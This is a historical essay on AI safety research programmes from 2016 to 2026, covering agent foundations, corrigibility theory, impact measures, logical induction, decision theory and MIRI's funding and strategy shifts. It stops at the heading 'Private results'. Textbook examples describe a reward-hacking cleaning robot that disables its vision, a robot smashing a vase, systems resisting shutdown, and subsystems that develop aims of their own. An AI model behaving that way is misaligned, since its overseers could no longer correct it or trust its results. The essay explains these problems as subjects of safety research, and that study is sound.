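# AI safety research programmes that stalled or shrank, 2016 to 2026

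## What a stalled research programme is, and the state of AI safety in 2016

Technical AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm their designers didn't intend. In 2016 a few dozen people did this work. By 2026 the field had large workshops, government institutes and departments inside the leading AI companies. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) includes several early headcounts. One, by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the field at about 30 researchers in 2017 and about 100 in 2022. A workshop in San Diego in December 2025 drew more than 300 people. Its opening speaker, whose remarks appear in *AI in 2025*, said interest had exploded since ChatGPT came out.

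Some of the field's oldest lines of work did not share in this growth. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of reasoning, decisions and goals, which its founders intended as groundwork for making powerful AI safe. Corrigibility theory is the study of how to build a system that does not resist being corrected or shut down. Impact measures are penalties meant to stop a system from changing the world more than its task requires. All three areas had a following in the mid-2010s, but they stayed small or shrank over the next decade.

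### Stalled, contracted and absorbed programmes

A research programme is a set of problems and methods that several researchers pursue together over years. It has stalled if its headcount and output stay flat while the field around it grows. Corrigibility theory fits this description, with a handful of people working on it both around 2015 and ten years later.

A programme has contracted if its headcount or output falls in absolute numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit in Berkeley, California, where agent foundations began, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. It turned to policy and public communication in 2023 and ended its agent foundations work in 2024.

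A programme has been absorbed into other work if researchers still study its question under another name or by another method. In 2016, for example, mostly theorists studied how a machine can learn what people want. Today AI companies do most of this work, and they train their products on human judgements.

Absorption is easy to mistake for decline because the labels change. By the summer of 2016, three overlapping lists of safety problems were in circulation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) included a chart matching their terms. The chart gives "impact measures" as another name for "domesticity", the term in an earlier list, and as a rough match for "avoiding negative side effects" in a third. Counting papers on "domesticity" after that year would have wrongly suggested that the research had collapsed.

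A falling share can mislead in a similar way. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts AI safety papers by topic, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers fell only if the total number of safety papers grew less than about 29-fold. The 2020 share may also be unreliable. According to the paper's chart, shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and the 2020 percentages would match 6 agent foundations papers out of 34. If those counts are right, the same 6 papers a year would make up 0.6% of a field that published 1,000.

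If a programme's share drops while its headcount holds, nobody has left, so the question is why newcomers went elsewhere. If its headcount drops, people who knew the work well gave it up, and their reasons are much better evidence about its quality than the newcomers' reasons.

### Agents, rewards and language models

Nearly all AI safety theory in 2016 concerned agents, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the idea back through economics. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value outcomes by an inner quantity, utility, rather than by money, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944. The founders of AI adopted the same standard, considering a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions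 can be expected to achieve its objectives.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. To compare actions, the agent takes each outcome that might follow from an action, multiplies its utility by its probability, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

It then picks the action *a* with the highest total. An agent that rates success at 10 and failure at 0 will choose a plan with a 90% chance of success (total 9) over one with an 80% chance (total 8), even if the 80% plan looks safer and would suit its owner better for reasons the function omits.

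Reinforcement learning produces such an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The straight route through the vase takes 3 seconds and earns 7 points, while the way round takes 5 seconds and earns 5. The robot learns to smash the vase because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it.

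A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. This enables it to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Companies then adjust it using human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning steers the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. No system of this kind existed in 2016. Amodei and colleagues listed recent successes in computer vision, video games, self-driving cars and the board game Go, and safety researchers usually had in mind a robot or a game player with an explicit reward.

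### The field in 2016

Many AI researchers in 2016 did not want to discuss long-term risks. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that speakers at the four White House symposia on AI that summer repeatedly insisted that the talks should deal only with short-term issues. She had watched the symposia for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from new technology.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) gives the best picture of the small AI safety community and its spending. In 2014 almost all the work was done at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which together spent $1.75 million. By 2016 spending had reached about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations, many of them small academic projects with grants from the Future of Life Institute. MIRI was still the largest technical group and spent $1.75 million that year. Google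 DeepMind had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had arrived at the very end of the year, and OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. In total, the main technical teams had about a dozen people. The industry numbers are based on conversations and guesswork, and the estimate leaves out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as software verification, for other reasons.

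MIRI had published its technical agenda at the end of 2014, with supporting papers on six problems, including corrigibility and decision theory. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describes the purpose as developing basic concepts and theory that engineers could use later, since little was known about what advanced systems would look like. In July 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, closer to the machine learning of the time, and said it would divide its time about equally between the two. Three of the second agenda's eight problems concerned systems that imitate or consult people, and the other five, including impact measures, concerned systems that act on their own.

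In one of MIRI's illustrations, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. A robot that detects ambiguity would notice that it is unsure whether cats are food and ask, while one with conservative concepts would assume that they are not. MIRI added that it was unclear how to formalise the conservative kind of reasoning.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had come out a month earlier, in June, from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues wanted to win over mainstream machine-learning researchers. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and argued that researchers could study these productively without invoking superintelligent machines. They sorted the problems by where the mistake arises and used a fictional office-cleaning robot as the running example.

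A designer may write down the wrong goal. A cleaning robot might then break a vase while it works (negative side effects), or disable its own vision because it earns reward when it sees no mess (reward hacking). A designer may also know the right goal but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the office staff about every object, so it must learn from rare checks (scalable oversight). Finally, the goal may be right but the learning process may go wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping should never try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

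For each problem, the paper proposed approaches and experiments, and often pointed out how the obvious approach would fail. For example, penalising a robot for any difference between the current and initial states of the world might prevent side effects, but the robot would then resist every change, including those other people make. One could instead compare the world with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box. The programme on impact measures grew out of difficulties like these.

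Amodei and colleagues placed MIRI's research "at a more philosophical level" and described their own focus as empirical. MIRI described the disagreement fairly, saying that agent foundations began with the long-term problems that people understood least, while *Concrete Problems* began with those that were easiest to connect to existing systems. The two camps were on good terms. Amodei and colleagues thanked Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's second agenda, for her comments, and Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

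The third event of that summer was the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, announced in CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (29 August 2016). Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, led the centre with colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Its likely topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people value by watching what they do.

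Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. The funder reasoned that new academic centres had often helped philanthropists build new fields, and that a home at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter this one. It gave even odds that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It knew of no other donor likely to give substantial sums soon, so such a centre's prospects depended heavily on one organisation's judgement.

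Theoretical research was in a strong position at the end of 2016. AI Impacts called MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project in the field and recommended, for the sake of diversity, that more senior researchers take up the problems in *Concrete Problems*.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Agent foundations and related fields may simply be slow, making lasting progress over decades with few people, as many areas of pure mathematics do. In a slow field, researchers stay, a student joins now and then, and results accumulate, so that a theorem from one year is used in proofs five years later. Annual output may be tiny. A slow field can stall without any harm to its prospects, but it should not shrink for long. If people leave and nobody replaces them, or if each new paper starts from scratch, this explanation becomes hard to defend.

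A dead end is a line of work whose own results showed that it would not reach its goal. First somebody publishes an obstacle, such as a proof that no design can meet all the requirements at once, or a series of counterexamples that defeats each new proposal. Then people leave and give the obstacle as their reason. They would leave even without a better job offer, and they would move into different kinds of work from one another.

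Outside doubts about a research programme do not make it a dead end. A reader who commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* was sceptical that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought that safety and capability would have to develop together. The reader may turn out to be right, but this was a forecast that could have been made before the programme had proved anything.

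Diversion is the loss of people or money to a more attractive neighbouring line of work, whatever the merits of the original one. If diversion explains a programme's decline, people leave after better-paid or better-regarded jobs appear, and most go to the same place, even if nobody has published an obstacle to the research. There were signs of this as early as 2016. AI Impacts reported that several key researchers had moved from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI. It put the cost of an industry researcher at roughly $300,000 a year, and estimated that someone who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much as before. These moves are weak evidence of diversion on their own, since a researcher can change employer and keep working on the same problem, and MIRI's research team had grown considerably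 since 2014.

More than one explanation can be true. A programme may hit a mathematical obstacle in the same year that one of its researchers gets a job offer, and a researcher who accepts the offer may prefer to talk about the obstacle. Comparing programmes helps separate the two causes, because all of them faced the same job market but differed in how many mathematical obstacles they met. If a programme with no known obstacle shrank as fast as one with several, the job market probably contributed more to the decline than the mathematics did.

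A departure is harder to classify when a researcher thinks the theory is sound and cares little about pay, but leaves because powerful AI seems likely to arrive before the theory is ready. MIRI considered this possibility in 2016, when it designed its second agenda to be more useful if advanced AI came relatively soon. In the records, a theorist who leaves for this reason and joins a language-model team looks the same as a case of diversion. One who goes into policy, as MIRI itself did, fits none of the three patterns. We cannot classify such cases from dates and destinations alone, so the reasons people gave at the time must also count as evidence.

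## The mathematics of agent foundations, 2013 to 2018

The formula for expected utility describes an agent that stands outside the world it acts on and has unlimited time to compute. A chess program comes close to this, because nothing on the board represents the program itself. MIRI's researchers were concerned with a powerful AI that would run on a physical computer inside the world it was trying to predict. It could rewrite its own code or build a successor. It would be too small to hold an exact model of its surroundings, and people or other programs could read its code and predict its actions.

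The most general formal model of an intelligent agent had the same gap. In AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, the agent considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives simpler worlds more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so none of the worlds AIXI considers can contain AIXI itself. The agent therefore cannot represent the possibility that one of its actions will damage its own hardware.

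From about 2013, MIRI and its collaborators worked on three problems: how an agent can trust a successor that reasons the way it does, how it can assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and how it should choose when others can predict its choice. Work on the shutdown problem, part of the same agenda, grew into corrigibility theory.

### Trusting a successor

An AI that can design a better version of itself needs some assurance, before switching it on, that the new version and its successors will pursue the same goal. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this work appeared, describes an agent that reproduces itself in this way as "tiling itself", like identical tiles covering a floor. In 2013, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a draft paper on the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He had done the research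 with Marcello Herreshoff, and Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine it at a workshop in November 2012.

The paper dealt with agents that act only on proof. Agent A1 works in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves the goal G. Now A1 considers building A2, which follows the same rule with the same T. A1 cannot check A2's actions one by one, since A2 will meet situations that A1 has not foreseen. It has to argue in general terms:

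1. If A2 takes an action b, then T proves that b achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So if A2 takes b, then b achieves G.

"Whatever T proves is true" looks harmless, but A1 accepts only what it can prove in T. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out such a proof. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and use ⊢ to mark what T proves. Then

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

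By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. If T could prove this statement for every φ, it could therefore prove 1 = 2. A consistent T cannot prove 1 = 2, so A1 never finds the proof it needs and never builds A2. Researchers named this the Löbian obstacle.

One way around this is to give A1 a stronger system, T plus an axiom that T is reliable. A1 can then build an A2 that uses plain T. But A2 can only build successors that use something weaker still, and after a fixed number of generations no more can be built. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms gets about a hundred generations of successors, each with weaker mathematics than the agent that built it, whereas self-improvement is meant to produce stronger ones.

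Löb's theorem also led to a positive result about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other will cooperate. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If T proved φ, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so φ would be true. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ, and both programs cooperate. A version of the result holds for programs with limited time and memory. In earlier schemes, programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a one-line difference in code was enough to prevent cooperation.

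The Löbian obstacle is the nearest thing in agent foundations to a dead-end result, because it is a theorem that permanently ruled out one approach, though only for agents that insist on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he had no positive result to offer. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Twelve years passed between Armstrong's suggestion and this sketch, so the probabilistic approach attracted very little work.

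### Why probability theory fails for mathematics

An agent that reasons with probabilities needs them for mathematical statements too, because claims about what a program will output are mathematical, but ordinary probability theory cannot supply those probabilities.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, we cannot work it out by thinking. But if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, we are uncertain only because we have not done the calculation.

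Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies φ. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory therefore cannot represent the uncertainty of somebody who has not yet worked out the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. Later authors proposed relaxing the rule until somebody proves the implication, but this does not settle what probability φ should have in the meantime.

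The classic argument for the laws of probability also sets too high a standard. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended these laws by showing that a bookmaker can sell a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, to anyone whose probabilities violate them. But a bookmaker can do the same to a customer who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a customer who knows every logical fact is safe.

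### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues, all at MIRI, kept the bookmaker but limited his computing power. In their construction, every sentence of a formal language has a price between $0 and $1 on each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process produces proofs. By day *n*, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

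A trader is a program that takes the day's number and all prices so far, including today's, and returns a set of orders to buy and sell at today's prices. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Without such a limit, a trader could calculate which sentences were true and beat any market.

Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9 and could still lose it all, as far as anyone has proved. From day 10, every share is certain to be worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead. The trader has exploited the market, because the gain keeps growing while the possible loss never exceeded $4.50.

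The general definition also has to cover sentences that nobody ever proves. Let $T_i$ be the trader's orders on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and let $D_n$ be the theorems listed by day *n*. Let $\mathbb{W}$ be a "world", an assignment of true or false to every sentence that agrees with $D_n$ and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Then collect every value that the trader's holdings could have:

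$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

The trader exploits the market if this set has a floor but no ceiling, that is, if losses are bounded and profits are not.

Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is listed as a theorem, at least one set of shares is worth $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase, even though neither sentence ever pays out.

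Garrabrant and colleagues define a *logical inductor* as a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Their main theorem is that a computable market of this kind exists for any process of proof.

The definition of a trader also requires orders to vary continuously with prices, because otherwise no market could meet the criterion. For example, the sentence "this sentence's price is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders profit by buying it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they profit by selling it. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents trades at every price. If its orders vary continuously, there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

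### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs describe a trader who would profit if the market had some unreasonable habit, which shows that a logical inductor cannot have that habit.

The price of each sentence must settle down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The settled prices must obey the laws of probability, since any violation would allow riskless profit. Settled prices also never reach $0 or $1 for a sentence that nobody can prove or disprove. If the price of such a sentence sank towards zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but would hold an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth $1.

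These results describe what happens after infinite time, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski already had sensible probabilities in the limit. The main advance concerns the probabilities along the way. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes an enormous time to run, and there is no general proof that its output is always one of these. For each input *n*, the statement "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it may require running the program. The price of the *n*th statement on day *n* still approaches $1, long before that statement is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

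When there is no pattern to find, prices approach frequencies. For example, if no efficient method can predict certain very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If exactly one of several statements must be true, the sum of their prices approaches $1, even while nobody knows which one is true. For the slow program, the statements "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" might have prices of 20, 30 and 50 cents.

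Logical inductors also handle some of the self-reference that blocked tiling agents. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic gives probability approaching 1 to the statement that no proof of a contradiction exists within any length that a computer could calculate. The probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent without any limit on length stays strictly between 0 and 1. On the sentence "this sentence's price on day *n* is below 80 cents", the price converges to 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell on which side it will fall. And a logical inductor trusts its later probabilities, roughly in the sense that

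$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

Conditional on a sentence φ later having a probability above 95%, its probability today is at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a smoothed version of this condition, because the sharp version fails for paradoxical sentences. The result is a probabilistic relative of the step "whatever the theory T proves is true", but it concerns beliefs and does not guarantee anything about a successor's actions.

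Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier researchers wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They built the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and showed that ten more follow. One property it lacks is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as examples accumulate. No computable method can have both this property and consistency in the limit.

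Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a short version of the result, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at a conference on reasoning about knowledge. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which studies markets in statements that nobody can settle, still describes the result as the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

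### Why nobody can run the algorithm

The algorithm sets each day's prices by predicting what traders will do. This is fairly simple in principle for a single trader. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day *n*, for a total of less than $1 over all days.

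The algorithm handles every trader at once by merging them into one. It lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing every program with every time limit. It limits each trader's orders so that they cannot lose more than a budget of *b* dollars, gives trader number *k* with this budget a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, and adds all the orders together. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The prices prevent the combined trader from doing so, so no single trader can exploit the market either.

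The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. To set each day's prices, it tries possible price lists one by one until it finds one that works, and it checks each against every assignment of true and false to the sentences being considered. A hundred sentences have about $10^{30}$ such assignments. The trader that detects a useful pattern may also come late in the list of traders. Trader number 100 has a total weight of less than one part in $10^{30}$, so its orders barely move the prices at first.

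Even with enough computing power to run the algorithm, the guarantees are weak for practical purposes because they describe what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The criterion ignores any finite number of bad days, so it implies nothing about the quality of the probabilities on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for example, that one can set every price to zero on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor. The algorithm also cannot choose which questions to work on, which an agent making a decision would need to do. Garrabrant and colleagues described their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

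### Choosing when others can predict you

The expected-utility formula uses the probability of each outcome given an action. If somebody has already predicted the action, the meaning of "given" is unclear. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that you would leave the transparent box.

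Causal decision theory, the most common view among philosophers, counts only what the action brings about. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and your choice cannot change that. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, then

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q \qquad\quad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$$

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. Yet people who reason like this usually find the opaque box empty.

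Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave their answer in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their view an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function, and the agent should ask which output of this function would lead to the best result. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out the same function. Changing the output therefore changes both the choice and, 99% of the time, the forecast:

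$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$
$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

So the agent takes one box. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, gives the same numbers here.

Functional decision theory disagrees with causal and evidential decision theory about a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit invented. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies 99% of the time. If being left behind counts as a loss of $1,000,000, a person who would pay loses $10,990 on average, because they pay the fare 99% of the time and are wrongly left behind 1% of the time. A person who would not pay loses $990,000 on average. Functional decision theory recommends paying, while causal and evidential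 decision theory both recommend keeping the money once you reach the city, since you are already safe. An honest follower of either of those two theories therefore tends to be left in the desert.

Such cases matter more for software than for people, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it will do, and two copies will make the same choice in the same situation.

The philosopher William MacAskill attacked the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case in which you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it holds a bomb that will kill you if you take it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she forecast that you would choose the right-hand box. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box and certain death. Its defenders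 reply that people who would choose the left-hand box almost never find a bomb in it, and so almost always save $100. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by its results from here on, given what the agent can see, or by how agents who choose that way fare across all the situations they might meet, and calculation cannot settle that disagreement.

There is also a technical gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged. An agent that takes one box has to consider what would happen if its function returned "both boxes". But the function returns "one box" as a matter of mathematics, so the agent has to reason from a falsehood, and in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood. Mathematicians do this kind of reasoning informally, for example when they say that certain exotic elliptic curves would exist if Fermat's last theorem were false, but no formal theory reproduced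 this skill. Garrabrant and colleagues included it in their list of 17 properties and called the case of logical induction interesting but unclear.

### The outside review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, and it found the work hard to judge. It asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months and received five, four on logical uncertainty and one on programs that reason about programs like themselves. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also reviewed the papers, with two of them reading each one. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's whole agenda.

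The fifth result, logical induction, was the programme's strongest. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential, so the external reviewers never saw it. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They made an exception for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which one reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy held its view of the work's relevance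 tentatively, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be valuable.

Open Philanthropy therefore declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because its judgment of the research might be wrong and few others would fund it, and partly to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the problem.

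MIRI (2016) responded to the reviews on 6 September, calling them "generally negative" and most of their criticisms reasonable. It had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussion. Its main objection concerned two papers, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, which the reviewers had thought unimportant and unlikely to lead anywhere. According to MIRI, these papers had led directly to logical induction.

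The mathematical results support MIRI's view on this point. *Inductive Coherence* proposed a standard for reasonable probabilities, and every logical inductor meets it. The definition of apparent randomness in *Logical Induction* builds on the other paper. One result led to the next within a year, which fits a slow field better than a dead end.

MIRI's reply is weaker on the objection about relevance, which rested on a forecast of how powerful AI would arrive. The four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they had a stake in a competing approach. Christiano, the most optimistic of them, had thought about these questions longest. Ten years later, every leading AI system is built with deep learning, so the scenario in which the reviewers expected least from the agenda has become much more likely. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2017, it mentioned its earlier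 strong reservations but raised the amount to $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

### "Embedded Agency" and the problems in 2018

In the autumn of 2018 Demski and Garrabrant restated the whole programme in *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated series of posts that contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, sees the screen, presses buttons and never worries that the game might change his brain. Emmy lives inside her game, is made of the same material as the rest of it, and has to model a world that contains her. Existing theory describes agents like Alexei, and the series sorts what that theory leaves out about agents like Emmy into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

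In decision theory, an agent that reasons about its own code can go wrong even in a trivial choice between $5 and $10. The agent looks for a proof of a statement such as "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $10", and then takes the option with the larger amount. Suppose it first finds a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the claim about the $10 is true by default. So if a proof of the bad statement exists, the statement is true, and by Löb's theorem a proof does exist. The agent can therefore choose the smaller sum without making a logical error. Functional decision theory had given a rule for which question an agent should ask, but nobody had a general method for answering it.

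Researchers made the most progress on embedded world-models, the problem of representing a world larger than oneself. "Logical Induction" showed that a computable method can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims without knowing all their consequences. It did not show how to do so with a realistic amount of computation, or how to decide what to think about. Another difficulty is that standard learning guarantees assume the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, which is false for an agent too small to hold a full description of its world.

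Robust delegation covers both trust in successors and the older worry about people delegating to machines. By 2018 the obstacle to agents that rely on proof was well understood, but there was still no tiling theorem for agents that rely on probability. Demski and Garrabrant added Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. A successor that maximises an approximation of its maker's goal may therefore do badly on the goal itself.

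Subsystem alignment had the least theory behind it. It concerns the risk that a powerful search inside an agent may produce a part with aims of its own. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having children, but humans developed aims of their own and invented contraception. From 2019 researchers studied this problem as "inner alignment", mainly in trained neural networks, so this part of the programme merged into machine learning research.

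At the end of 2018, agent foundations had one major theorem, a clear account of why agents that demand proof cannot trust their equals, and a decision rule whose central concept was still undefined. None of the four problems had a full solution, and engineers could not yet build anything with the results. Apart from the Löbian obstacle to proof-based trust, nobody had shown that any of the programme's main goals was out of reach.

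## MIRI's retreat from agent foundations and who carried on, 2017 to 2026

By the time Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* in the autumn of 2018, agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main research. The year before, the institute had begun a different kind of work that relied on programmers as much as on mathematicians. Over the next six years it gave up that work too, turned to policy and closed its theory team.

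### Engineers beside the mathematicians

In December 2017 MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI 2017). MIRI thought somebody would probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and could use it safely only if they understood how each part of the system contributed to its thinking. It doubted that developers could make most designs safe afterwards without delays of several years, so it thought researchers had to find designs that people could understand before the field settled on others.

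In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the new work in general terms. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks by adjusting their numbers step by step to reduce errors. Gradient descent works well but leaves designers with little idea how the finished system reaches its answers. MIRI was also trying to build pieces of reasoning that people could understand, and running experiments on particular safety problems. It wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language built around mathematical functions.

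Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Students today can think clearly about infinity because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts and taught them. Soares valued logical induction because it had cleared up some confusion of this kind.

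He gave two main reasons for the new direction. Agent foundations had depended on an unusual type of mathematician, whereas the new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds. Many people at MIRI were also alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing, although they disagreed about how much time was left. More funding allowed MIRI to try the new work without dropping the old.

Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem while working on the new projects, and he promised a paper. MIRI's fundraising appeal that winter still listed the paper as forthcoming. Hiring was also slow, and the appeal reported that MIRI had so far added two research staff towards its goal of ten.

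### Private results

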